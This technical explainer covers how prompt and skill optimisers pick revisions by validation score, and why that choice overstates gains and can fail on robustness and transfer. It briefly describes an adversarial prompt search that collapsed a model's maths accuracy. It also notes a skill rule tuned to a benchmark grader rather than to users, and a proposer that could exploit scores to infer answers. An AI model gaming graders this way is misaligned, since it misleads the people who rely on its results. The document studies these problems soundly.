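# Choosing optimised prompts and agent skills by validation score, and why the choice can fail on robustness and transfer tests

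## How prompts and skills are optimised and chosen

Prompt optimisation automatically rewrites the instructions given to a language model to raise its score on some class of tasks. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Developers use it when retraining would cost too much, or when they cannot retrain a model because its owner sells access but does not release the weights. They now also use it to rewrite the instruction files and control code of agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results.

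A program that optimises prompts or skills writes many revisions. It nearly always chooses among them by running each one on a set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that scores best. That revision can score lower on new tasks of the same kind than it did on the original set. It can also do worse than a rejected revision when the inputs, the tasks or the model change.

### What the optimiser rewrites

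A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do with its input. Many systems chain several model calls together, each with its own prompt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimised the prompts in one such system, which answers questions by searching Wikipedia, summarising the results and searching again. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. The optimised prompt fills most of a page, with guidance that the first search tends to cover only one of the entities in the question, and with examples. In one example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

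A skill is a reusable text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads to do a class of tasks. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, produced skills of 379 to 1,995 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for work such as editing spreadsheets and answering questions about documents. One rule in their spreadsheet skill is to write computed values into the cells instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. This suits a benchmark whose grader reads cell values, but it might not suit a user who asked for a live formula.

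The harness is everything around a fixed model that shapes how it works: prompts, skills, tools, memory and control code. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding agents, are harnesses. A skill is only a text file, so a developer can copy it from one to the other. *Optimizers*, a guide to the optimisers in the DSPy programming framework, says that an optimiser may change instructions, demonstrations (worked examples inside the prompt) and weights. Prompt optimisation covers the first two.

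### The loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe the step that these programs share as "keep-if-better". With one current version, the incumbent, the loop runs like this:

1. The model attempts some tasks with the incumbent, and the program records what happened.
2. A proposer, which may be the same model or a stronger one, reads the failures and writes a revision, the candidate.
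3. The program scores the candidate on a set of tasks with known answers.
4. An acceptance rule decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, and the loop starts again.

Write $c$ for the incumbent, $c'$ for the candidate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the scoring tasks, and let $r(c, x)$ be 1 if the model solves task $x$ with version $c$ and 0 if it fails. The measured gain is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(c', x_i) - r(c, x_i)\right].$$

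The hat marks $\hat{\Delta}$ as an estimate of the true gain, $\Delta$, which is the same average over all tasks of that kind. Nobody can run all of those tasks, so $\Delta$ can't be measured directly. Greedy acceptance keeps the best-scoring candidate whenever $\hat{\Delta}$ is above zero.

Only tasks on which the two versions differ contribute to the sum. Suppose that, out of 20 tasks, the candidate solves four that the incumbent failed and fails three that the incumbent solved (the broken tasks). The measured gain is one task in 20, or 5 points, so greedy acceptance keeps the candidate.

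People run the same loop by hand. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) considers a social scientist who tries several prompts on a labelled sample of texts and keeps the one whose outputs best match the labels. This choice rests on the same kind of score that an automated search uses.

### Three sets of tasks, three uses of a score

A careful experiment divides its tasks into three sets. The proposer sees results from the feedback set, which papers usually call the training set. Scores on the validation set, also called the selection or development set, determine which candidate survives. The test set is used only for the final report. The feedback and validation sets are separate because a proposer that has read a task can write its answer, or something close to it, into the revision. The test set is separate because, even if the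 proposer never reads a validation task, the program picks the winner by comparing many candidates on those tasks, so the winner's validation score can overstate how well it performs on new ones.

The sets are often small:

| Source | Tasks | Feedback | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | HotpotQA, questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 150 | 300 | 300 |
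| Agrawal and colleagues | AIME, competition mathematics | 45 | 45 | 30, each run five times |
| Agrawal and colleagues | PUPA, answering queries without leaking private data | 111 | 111 | 221 |
| Yang and colleagues | ALFWorld, household tasks in a text simulation | 39 | 140 | 134 |

On the 45 AIME problems, one extra solution moves the validation score by 2.2 points.

The feedback and validation sets are not always separate. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that when a user supplies no validation set, GEPA uses the feedback set instead. GEPA then chooses among revisions using tasks the proposer has already seen.

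An optimiser can use a validation score to accept or refuse an edit, choose which version to revise next, and pick the version to deliver. SkillOpt, GEPA and MIPROv2 handle these decisions differently.

### SkillOpt: small edits and a strict gate

SkillOpt improves a single skill file. One model does the tasks and a second, usually stronger, model writes the edits. The program first scores the starting skill on the validation set. At each step, the task model attempts 40 feedback tasks with the current skill in context. The program sorts the records of these attempts into failures and successes and passes them to the second model in groups of eight, because a single failed attempt tends to yield a fix for only that case. The second model is instructed to look for patterns common to the group and not to include values specific to one task.

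Each group yields proposals to add, delete or replace a passage. The second model merges them, prioritises those that correct failures, and ranks the result. By default it keeps at most four edits, and this limit falls to two as the run goes on. Yang and colleagues call the limit a textual learning rate, after the step size in neural-network training. They worry that an unrestricted rewrite can erase rules that already work.

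The program applies the surviving edits together and scores the resulting candidate on the whole validation set. The candidate replaces the current skill only if it scores strictly higher, so the current skill is always the highest-scoring one so far. The comparison uses the current skill's stored score instead of testing the skill again. If luck raised that score, every later candidate has to beat the inflated score to replace the skill.

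The program records each rejected edit with the drop in score it caused, and the second model receives these records for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the feedback tasks). The second model therefore gets some information about the validation set through the scores, but it does not see the tasks themselves. From the second epoch on, the program also reruns 20 feedback tasks with the previous epoch's skill and the current one. The second model uses the comparison to write longer-term guidance, which must pass the same gate.

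After four epochs, SkillOpt exports the best skill. Few edits end up in it. In six runs with GPT-5.5 as both task model and editor, the final skills contained one to four accepted updates.

Other skill optimisers use different gates. *MedSkill-E$^{2}$* (2026), which revises skills for medical agents, runs every validation task three times for each version and averages the results. The original skill is always a candidate and is kept if it ties with a revision. If two revisions tie, the one with the smaller edit is chosen. Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from a model answering differently each time, but not the noise that comes from which tasks happen to be in the validation set.

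### GEPA: a pool of candidates

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of versions, while SkillOpt keeps one incumbent. The pool starts with the original system, which the program scores on every validation task. In each round, the program picks a parent from the pool and one of its prompts to revise. It runs the parent on three tasks drawn at random from the feedback set, then gives the proposer the current prompt, the model's reasoning, the score, and any text the grader produced, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the search missed.

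The proposer writes a new prompt, and the program runs the revised system on the same three tasks. If the average score does not improve, the program discards the revision. This check takes little compute but is coarse, since one more success out of three is enough to pass when tasks are scored as right or wrong. A revision that passes joins the pool, and only then does the program score it on the full validation set. The validation score is used to choose parents and the final version, but not to decide which revisions enter the pool.

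GEPA's distinguishing feature is how it chooses parents, the candidates it revises. It first records which candidates have the top score on each validation task. It then removes any candidate that another matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. From the rest it draws a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which the candidate has the top score. A candidate with a mediocre average can therefore become a parent if it alone solves a few hard tasks. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always revising the candidate with the best average, using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. The best-average rule raised test scores by 6.05 points over the starting system, and GEPA's rule raised them by 12.44.

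When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. The search is designed to keep candidates varied, but the final choice depends only on this average. Validation uses most of GEPA's runs.

### MIPROv2: a fixed pool and a statistical search

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, on which MIPROv2 is based. MIPROv2 prepares all its candidate instructions and demonstrations before the search begins. First it runs the system on training inputs and saves the successful runs as possible demonstrations. Then a proposer model writes a set of candidate instructions for each prompt, using a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the successful runs. In the comparison with GEPA, MIPROv2 had 18 instructions and 18 sets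 of demonstrations to choose from, which makes 324 combinations for a system with one prompt.

Scoring every combination on the whole set of tasks would take too much computation, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model uses the trials so far to estimate which choices tend to go with high scores. The program picks a promising combination, scores it on a random minibatch of tasks and updates the estimates. At intervals, it takes the combination with the best average over its minibatches and scores it on the whole set. DSPy's defaults are 35 tasks per minibatch and a full evaluation every five steps. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring combination among those it evaluated on the whole set.

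MIPRO does not keep a current best combination that new candidates must beat. It also does not write new instructions in response to failures during the search, a limitation that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out. It uses the scores only to choose which combination to try next and which to return. The original MIPRO drew both its minibatches and its full evaluations from the training set, which also supplied the demonstrations. Later studies of MIPROv2 used a separate validation set.

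### Three later examinations

After a program has chosen a prompt or skill, a researcher can test it in three ways. A same-source test uses new tasks from the same source as the validation set, such as the 300 HotpotQA test questions. It shows whether the score stays about as high when only the sample of tasks changes.

A robustness evaluation keeps the task the same but changes the input or its surroundings, for example by paraphrasing, adding noise or changing the order. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmful changes. The search added trivia, such as the length of the Nile, to a prompt for AIME problems, but left the task and the required answer format unchanged. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. This is a worst case because the search was designed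 to find harmful changes, and ordinary variation in wording may not have a similar effect.

A transfer evaluation tests the chosen prompt or skill on another benchmark, model or harness. Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt's skills in all three ways, and agents scored higher with each transferred skill than with no skill.

Some published test sets fall between these types. IFBench is a benchmark of instructions with constraints on the output. Agrawal and colleagues took their feedback and validation tasks for it from a training collection, and their test tasks from a set with 58 kinds of constraint not used during optimisation. The paper reports the result as a test score, but that score also measures some transfer.

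### A score that is too high and a choice that is wrong

Two quantities describe the first failure. Inflation is a version's validation score minus its accuracy on held-out tasks. Overstatement is the gain measured on the validation set minus the gain measured on held-out tasks, or equally the inflation of the final version minus that of the starting one. Hu and Tang found large overstatement in both GEPA and MIPROv2 when the validation set was small. Neither quantity, however, settles whether the program kept the right version. The figures in this table are invented to show why:

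| Invented run | Skill | Validation | Same-source test | Robustness | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| A | Kept | 80 | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| A | Rejected | 74 | 69 | 62 | 57 |
| B | Starting | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| B | Kept | 80 | 79 | 57 | 46 |
| B | Rejected | 74 | 74 | 70 | 63 |

In run A, the kept skill's validation score is inflated by 8 points. A developer who promised 80% would have promised too much, but would still have deployed the best of the three skills in every column. In run B, the validation score is accurate to within a point, so the same-source test reveals no problem. Yet the rejected skill is 13 points better than the kept one on altered inputs and 17 points better after transfer, where the kept skill does worse than the starting one.

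To correct the inflated score in run A, the developer only has to test the kept skill on new tasks from the same source. Detecting the failure in run B also requires saving the rejected skill and scoring both skills under the changed conditions. SkillOpt's transfer experiments compare the kept skill only with no skill and with a skill optimised directly for the new setting, so they do not show whether a rejected skill would have transferred better.

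A choice can also be wrong when conditions stay the same. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an independent study of GEPA and SkillOpt, reports a SkillOpt run on HotpotQA that accepted one edit out of 20. F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection set but fell by 3.22 points on held-out questions. The selection score overstated the gain by almost 19 points, and keeping the original skill would have been better. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, SkillOpt's gain was 6 points on the selection set and 3.6 on held-out questions, so the choice was still an improvement, though a smaller one than the selection score indicated.

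The conditions did change in one of Agrawal and colleagues' IFBench results. With Qwen3 8B, the starting system scored 36.90 on the unfamiliar constraints. A variant of GEPA that also merges prompts from different candidates returned a system that scored 28.23. The starting system was in the pool throughout, so the returned system must have scored at least as high on the validation set.

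## Why the highest validation score is too high

A validation score is an average over a sample of tasks, and a different sample would give a different average. Suppose a skill solves 70% of all tasks of some kind. It might solve 29 tasks in one random set of 45 and 34 in another. The typical size of these swings is the standard error, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a prompt or skill with true accuracy $p$ and a set of $n$ tasks. At 70% accuracy, it is 11.5 percentage points with 16 tasks, 6.8 with 45 and 2.6 with 300. To halve the error, a developer needs four times as many tasks.

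If the developer picks a version before looking at any scores, its validation score is unbiased, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average over many possible validation sets. The upward bias appears when the developer uses the scores to pick a version.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

An acceptance rule depends on the difference between two scores, the measured gain $\hat{\Delta}$. Running both versions on the same tasks makes this difference more precise, because a set with unusually hard tasks lowers both scores. Only disagreements count, each as $+1$ or $-1$, so if $q$ is the chance that the two versions disagree on a random task, the variance of one task's contribution is

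$$v = q - \Delta^2,$$

and the standard error of the measured gain is $\sqrt{v/n}$.

In the earlier example, the versions disagreed on seven of 20 tasks, so $v$ is about 0.35 and the standard error is 13 points. The measured gain of 5 points is enough for greedy acceptance, but it is weak evidence of an improvement rather than a loss.

Hu and Tang measured values of $v$ between about 0.03 and 0.2 for rewrites of one instruction. When $v$ is 0.1, the standard error is 7.9 points with 16 tasks and 2.0 points with 256. If two versions with 70% accuracy were tested on separate task sets of the same size, these errors would roughly double. Differences between an agent's repeated attempts at a task add more noise.

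### Picking the highest of several scores

Each candidate's score is its true accuracy plus an error due to luck. A candidate can come first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both, so the winner's error tends to be positive. This is the winner's curse, and the proof is short. Let $f_k$ be the true accuracy of candidate $k$ and $\hat{f}_k$ its score. The highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular candidate, including the one that is truly best. Averaging over all possible validation sets gives

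$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat{f}_k\right] \;\geq\; \max_k f_k .$$

The excess is zero only if the truly best candidate has the top score on every possible sample. The candidates' errors need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality for any decision made by optimising an average over a sample.

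The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest case. Three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

Smith and Winkler also varied the distance between the true values. Their original figures for the overestimate were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right. Both the gap and the overestimate are in units of the error's standard deviation:

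| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is truly best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options are equally good, the overestimate is largest, but the choice doesn't matter. At a gap of 0.4, the analyst picks a worse option half the time, and the overestimate is slightly smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates overestimating the winner from picking a worse option by defining regret as how far the chosen option falls short of the best one available. Say the winner has a validation score of 80 and a true accuracy of 70, while the best candidate has a true accuracy of 73. The winner's score is 10 points too high. Seven of those points are above the best candidate's true accuracy, and the other three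 are regret.

Noise can also make the choice worse as the search goes on. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, so they could calculate a classifier's true error. On each data set, they tuned the classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which estimates the true error by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On average, the estimate kept falling, but the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later steps were fitting chance patterns in the 64 examples.

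They found the same pattern on standard benchmarks when they compared a simple classifier with a more flexible one that had a separate setting for each input. The flexible classifier can reproduce the simple one's behaviour, so its best possible performance is at least as good. It usually scored better on the selection criterion, but it was significantly better on test data in only one of 13 benchmarks. On the "heart" benchmark, the flexible classifier had a better (lower) criterion value, 37.0 against 42.6, but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7%.

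Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection criterion. A criterion that overstated every candidate's accuracy by 10 points would be badly biased but would still always pick the most accurate candidate. An unbiased criterion whose errors differ by 10 points between candidates would often pick the wrong one. In their experiments, increasing the validation set from 64 examples to 256 brought the chosen settings much closer to the best ones.

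Developers can vary a prompt in far more ways than a classifier's settings, which leaves more room to overfit the validation score. However, Cawley and Talbot's search directly minimised its selection criterion. A prompt proposer usually works from failures on the feedback set and gets much less information about the validation set, so the effect per candidate may be smaller.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

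Hu and Tang's selection model gives the size of the bias for one round of a loop. The proposer writes $K$ revisions of the same incumbent, and the program scores all of them on the same $n$ tasks. The measured gain of revision $k$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + u + \eta_k .$$

The true gains $\Delta_k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the true spread between candidates. All the candidates share the error $u$. For instance, if the incumbent happened to do badly on these tasks, every revision looks better by the same amount. A shared error can't change which candidate comes first, but it can change whether the winner passes the acceptance rule. The last term, $\eta_k$, is noise specific to one candidate, with standard deviation $e_\eta$ and variance $v_{cc}/n$, where $v_{cc}$ is half the per-task variance of the difference between two candidates' results.

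The measured gains therefore vary between candidates for two reasons, and the reliability

$$h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$$

is the share of that variance that comes from true differences. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. Hu and Tang's Proposition 1 then states that the winner appears to lead the average candidate by $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$, while its true lead is only $h_w^2$ times as large. When the validation set is fresh, the shared error averages zero and the expected overstatement is

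$$(1-h_w^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}.$$

Plant and animal breeders have long used the same calculation. If a breeder selects the tallest plants, the next generation is taller than average by only the heritable share of the parents' extra height.

As an illustration with invented values, take four candidates, a true spread of 3 points and a candidate-specific variance of 0.05 per task:

| | 16 tasks | 256 tasks |
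|---|---|---|
| Candidate-specific noise, $e_\eta$ | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Reliability, $h_w^2$ | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Winner's apparent lead over the average candidate | 6.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Winner's true lead | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |

With 16 tasks, the noise is larger than the true differences between candidates, so most of the winner's lead is luck. Selecting on the larger set gives a lower top score but a better choice.

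Adding candidates raises the winner's true and apparent leads over the average in the same proportion. In this example, running 64 candidates on 16 tasks each takes as many runs as running four candidates on 256 tasks each. The winner of the 64 would appear to be 14.9 points above average but would really be 3.3 points above. It would be a slightly better choice than the winner of the four, but its score would be much more inflated. The calculation leaves out the work of writing 60 more candidates and assumes that they are as varied as the first four.

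The normal distribution is a simplification. Some rewrites perform very badly, and a few of these increase $s$ without making the good candidates any easier to tell apart. Hu and Tang found that $h_w^2$ overstates the reliability in such cases, although the model's predictions were otherwise close to their measurements.

### When most proposals are harmful

When proposals tend to do harm, greedy acceptance adds to the bias by keeping only winners with a positive measured gain. For example, suppose a single candidate is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent, and its measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The measured gain is positive only if luck adds more than 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the candidate appears 2.6 points better on average, so the accepted gain is overstated by an average of 7.6 points. The average error across all measurements, including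 those that led to rejection, is still zero.

The share of harmful candidates among those accepted depends on how many harmful ones the proposer writes. Suppose 10 proposals in 100 help and 90 harm, and a noisy test accepts 80% of the helpful ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The loop then accepts 8 helpful proposals and 18 harmful ones. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite fixed the obvious faults of a one-line instruction, and most further rewrites were harmful. As an incumbent improves, a larger share of the possible changes would make it worse.

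Hu and Tang's Proposition 3 covers an extreme case in which all candidates are equally harmful ($s=0$ and $\mu<0$) and the program draws a fresh validation set every round. No selection among these candidates can help. Greedy acceptance nevertheless accepts one with probability

$$p = \Pr\left[\,u + e_\eta \max_k Z_k > |\mu|\,\right],$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal draws. True accuracy falls by $|\mu|p$ per round on average, while every accepted change shows a measured gain. The probability rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of tasks. With the noise levels from the table above, four candidates that are each 5 points worse, and no shared error, the loop would accept a harmful change in 56% of rounds with 16 tasks and in fewer than one round in 1,000 with 256.

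An actual loop would not keep declining at this rate, because a worse incumbent is easier to improve, which raises $\mu$. Hu and Tang present the result as describing a loop under fixed conditions. They also derive a stricter acceptance threshold from the distribution of true gains. Under their model with independent noise, greedy acceptance is the best rule only if proposals are neutral on average.

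### Reusing one validation set for many rounds

Most optimisers, including SkillOpt, GEPA and MIPROv2, reuse the same validation tasks throughout a run instead of drawing a fresh set each round. This changes the analysis because the current best candidate was selected partly through luck on those tasks.

The error in a measured gain is the candidate's score error minus the incumbent's. When the program accepts a candidate, the incumbent's inflation rises by the amount the gain was overstated, so inflation can build up over a run. In Hu and Tang's main experiment with 16 reused tasks, the incumbent's inflation, relative to that of the starting instruction, averaged 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 tasks, it rose from zero to 1.7 points.

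The incumbent's inflated validation score also sets a hidden threshold for replacing it. Say an incumbent has a true accuracy of 70% but a validation score of 78%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 74% and average luck scores 74% and fails to replace it. A harmful candidate with a true accuracy of 68% would have to score more than 10 points above its true accuracy to replace it. The inflated score blocks some real improvements and many harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

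The threshold is weaker if the candidates' scores benefit from the same luck as the incumbent's. A revision often keeps most of the incumbent's text, so it may succeed on the same validation tasks for the same accidental reasons. Much of the error then cancels when the two scores are compared. The net effect depends on how much error the scores share, which cannot be calculated from the fresh-set model.

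Hu and Tang give three pieces of evidence on lock-in, one of which comes from tests with 16 tasks. When a candidate replaced an already selected incumbent, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, whereas the fresh-set model implies 9.7. A lucky incumbent would produce this difference, because the error in its score is subtracted from the candidate's error when the gain is calculated.

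They also compared fresh and reused sets of 64 tasks on TREC, a benchmark in which a model classifies questions by the type of answer required. Over three runs each, the loops with fresh sets accepted 33 changes and the loops with reused sets accepted 16. Held-out accuracy rose by 14.4 points with fresh sets and by 21.3 with reused ones. Reuse may therefore have led to better choices, even though it makes the validation score less trustworthy. But this was a single exploratory setting, and the fresh-set loops also had fewer valid candidates to choose from in each round.

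The evidence does not settle how many real improvements a loop misses. Between the first round and rounds 11 to 20, the share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% to 1.7%. The share with a positive gain on 600 held-out tasks fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loops were rejecting useful changes. But most of those late gains were below 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so they could be noise. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost the same as the decline in measured gains. The proposer may have been producing fewer useful changes, and Hu and Tang do not claim to have isolated the cause.

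### A guarantee for a list fixed in advance

Hu and Tang's model describes average behaviour under assumptions about the candidates. Learning theory offers a guarantee that needs fewer assumptions. Let $m$ be the number of validation tasks and let each result lie between 0 and 1. For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that its score is off by $t$ or more at no more than $2e^{-2mt^2}$. For $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is no more than $N$ times as large. Setting $2Ne^{-2mt^2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ gives

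$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's score, including the winner's, is within $t$ of its true accuracy. For 50 candidates, 50 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ is about 28 percentage points, compared with about 19 for a single candidate.

The margin $t$ depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm. With 50 tasks, going from 50 candidates to 1,000 widens it from 28 points to 33. Keeping 50 candidates but going from 50 tasks to 300 narrows it from 28 points to 11. To guarantee a margin of 5 points for 50 candidates, a developer would need about 1,520 tasks. The guarantee allows the winner's true accuracy to be as much as $2t$ below the best candidate's, because the winner's score may be up to $t$ too high and the best candidate's up to $t$ too low. These margins are much wider than typical errors because they must hold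 for any set of candidates and any distribution of tasks.

Shen, Li and Zhang (2026), in *SkillOpt-Lite*, use a bound of this type to justify a validation gate in their simplified version of SkillOpt. They give a margin of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$, with no term for the number of candidates or for repeated use of the set. This fits a single skill chosen before validation, but it is too small for the best of 50, where the margin in the example should be 28 points rather than 19. Their advice to keep the validation tasks separate from the feedback tasks is still sound, but separation alone does not remove the winner's curse.

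A validation score can be useful even when it is inflated. In a trial by Shen and colleagues, a coding agent revised skills using one batch of records and no validation. The revised skills beat those from the full SkillOpt program on a mathematics benchmark and on questions about documents. On spreadsheet tasks, however, the revised skill did worse than the original, and a validation gate might have rejected it.

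The formula requires that the list of $N$ candidates is fixed before any are scored, but an optimiser writes its second candidate after scoring the first. Even a proposer that never reads a validation task receives information about the validation set, because the loop uses earlier validation scores to choose which version the proposer revises next. SkillOpt's proposer also sees how far each rejected edit lowered the score.

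This feedback widens the margin by an amount we can calculate. Suppose the proposer writes one candidate per round and learns only whether the loop accepted it. The number of possible histories doubles each round, and each history may lead to a different next candidate. Over 50 rounds, the proposer might have written any of up to $2^{50}-1$ candidates. The guarantee has to cover all of them, because the validation tasks influence which ones appear. With 50 tasks and the same $\delta$, the margin grows from 28 points to 62. If the proposer sees each score, which can take 51 different values on 50 tasks, the margin exceeds 100 points and the guarantee is no longer informative.

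These margins allow for a proposer that exploits the scores as fully as possible, for example to work out the answers to validation tasks. An ordinary proposer doesn't use the scores this way, so the inflation can be far smaller. Algorithms for reusable holdout sets narrow the margins by limiting how much information each comparison reveals.

### Bounds that use a prior over prompts

Another way to handle candidates written in response to scores is to cover every possible prompt from the start, with a tighter margin for the more plausible ones. Before anyone looks at the validation scores, assign each prompt $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, with the probabilities adding up to at most one. Giving each prompt the share $\delta P(h)$ of the tolerated failure probability leads to the margin

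$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

If the prior gives equal weight to $N$ prompts and none to any others, the formula reduces to the one for a fixed list. The guarantee holds for all prompts at once, so it covers the winner no matter when or how the proposer wrote it. Prompts with lower prior probability get wider margins. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds extend the idea to choosing a probability distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt.

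A language model can supply the prior, because it assigns a probability to any text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, improved such a prior by first telling the model what the prompt was for. They optimised prompts for deciding whether an online comment is hate speech, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and 150 to 300 examples. In most runs, they minimised the upper bound on the error instead of maximising accuracy. Minimising the bound favours prompts to which the language model assigns a high probability.

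With no description of the task, the best upper bound on the error was 88%, at 90% confidence. A two-sentence description lowered it to 47%. Part of the improvement came from testing the second prompt on more examples; with equal numbers of examples, the bounds were 73% and 47%. The prompt's actual test error was 11%. A bound of 47% is barely better than guessing at random on a yes-or-no question, but many bounds for language models exceed 100% and are therefore uninformative.

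Their comparison of winning prompts is also relevant to overfitting. The run that maximised accuracy returned a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics, with an error of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on the test set. The run that minimised the bound with the same description returned "Is this hate speech?", with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The prompt with the lower training error therefore had the higher test error, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the shorter prompt is better.

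Skills are much longer than these one-sentence prompts. If the prior gave each of the 379 tokens in SkillOpt's shortest skill a probability of about 37%, so that each added one unit to $\ln(1/P(h))$, a margin of 10 points would require about 19,000 validation tasks. A prior built around the starting skill could require fewer, because it would widen the margin only according to how improbable the edits are. The few small edits that SkillOpt accepts would then widen it much less than a complete rewrite would.

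## Why a validation set cannot reveal failure under changed conditions

With an unlimited validation set, the winner's curse would disappear, because every score would equal the candidate's true accuracy on tasks from the validation source. The program would then keep the best candidate for those tasks, but another candidate could still be better on a different mix of tasks.

### An exact score on the wrong mix

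Suppose a developer has a common type of task and a rare type, and two skills have the following true accuracies. All the figures are invented.

| | Common tasks | Rare tasks | Validation, 90% common | Use, 50% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 90 | 20 | 83 | 55 |
| Skill B | 80 | 70 | 79 | 75 |

Skill A scores 4 points higher than the other skill on validation but 20 points lower in use. The two skills perform equally well when five in six tasks are common, so A is the better choice only when the share of common tasks is higher than that. Adding more validation tasks from the same source would only make the program more likely to pick A.

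A developer who knew about the two types could score them separately. But a set of 50 tasks would include only about five rare ones, and A's accuracy on those five would have a standard error of 18 points. If the set contained no rare tasks, the scores would provide no information about them.

Learning theory does limit how far accuracy can move. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, cite guarantees of the form

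$$|\mathrm{acc}_D - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}| \leq d(D, D'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the original distribution of tasks $D$ and the new one $D'$. One such distance is total variation, which here is half the sum of the changes in the shares of each task type. Going from 90% common tasks to 50% gives a distance of 40 points. A's accuracy falls by 28 points and B's by 4, so both stay within the limit. But a limit of 40 points can't settle whether a 4-point lead will survive, and the developer has to know the new mix to calculate it.

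In this example, only the proportions change. A paraphrased input, a new harness or another model can also change a skill's accuracy on each type of task.

### How often an edit acts and how much it helps

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, which presents a method for evolving harnesses that transfer to new benchmarks, split the effect of an edit into two factors. Imagine running the incumbent and the edited version on the same task with the same random choices. The runs are identical until the edit first affects what happens. If it never does, both runs end with the same result. The whole average gain therefore comes from runs in which the edit acts. If $a$ is the share of such runs and $g$ is the average change in the success rate among them, the true gain is

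$$\Delta = a\,g .$$

Both factors can differ between the validation tasks and the new ones. Subtracting the two gains, then adding and subtracting $a_{\text{new}}\,g_{\text{val}}$, gives

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{val}} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{val}})\,g_{\text{val}} + a_{\text{new}}\,(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{val}}).$$

A hypothetical rule acts on 40% of validation tasks and raises the success rate on them by 10 points, for an overall gain of 4 points. On a benchmark where the rule helps as much but acts on only 5% of tasks, the overall gain is half a point. On another benchmark, it acts on 40% of tasks but lowers the success rate on them by 5 points, for an overall loss of 2 points.

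SkillOpt's rule about computed values in spreadsheets could fail in the second way, because it would apply just as often for users who want live formulas. A developer can sometimes count how often a rule's trigger fires on new tasks without knowing the right answers, but needs graded tasks to measure how much the rule helps.

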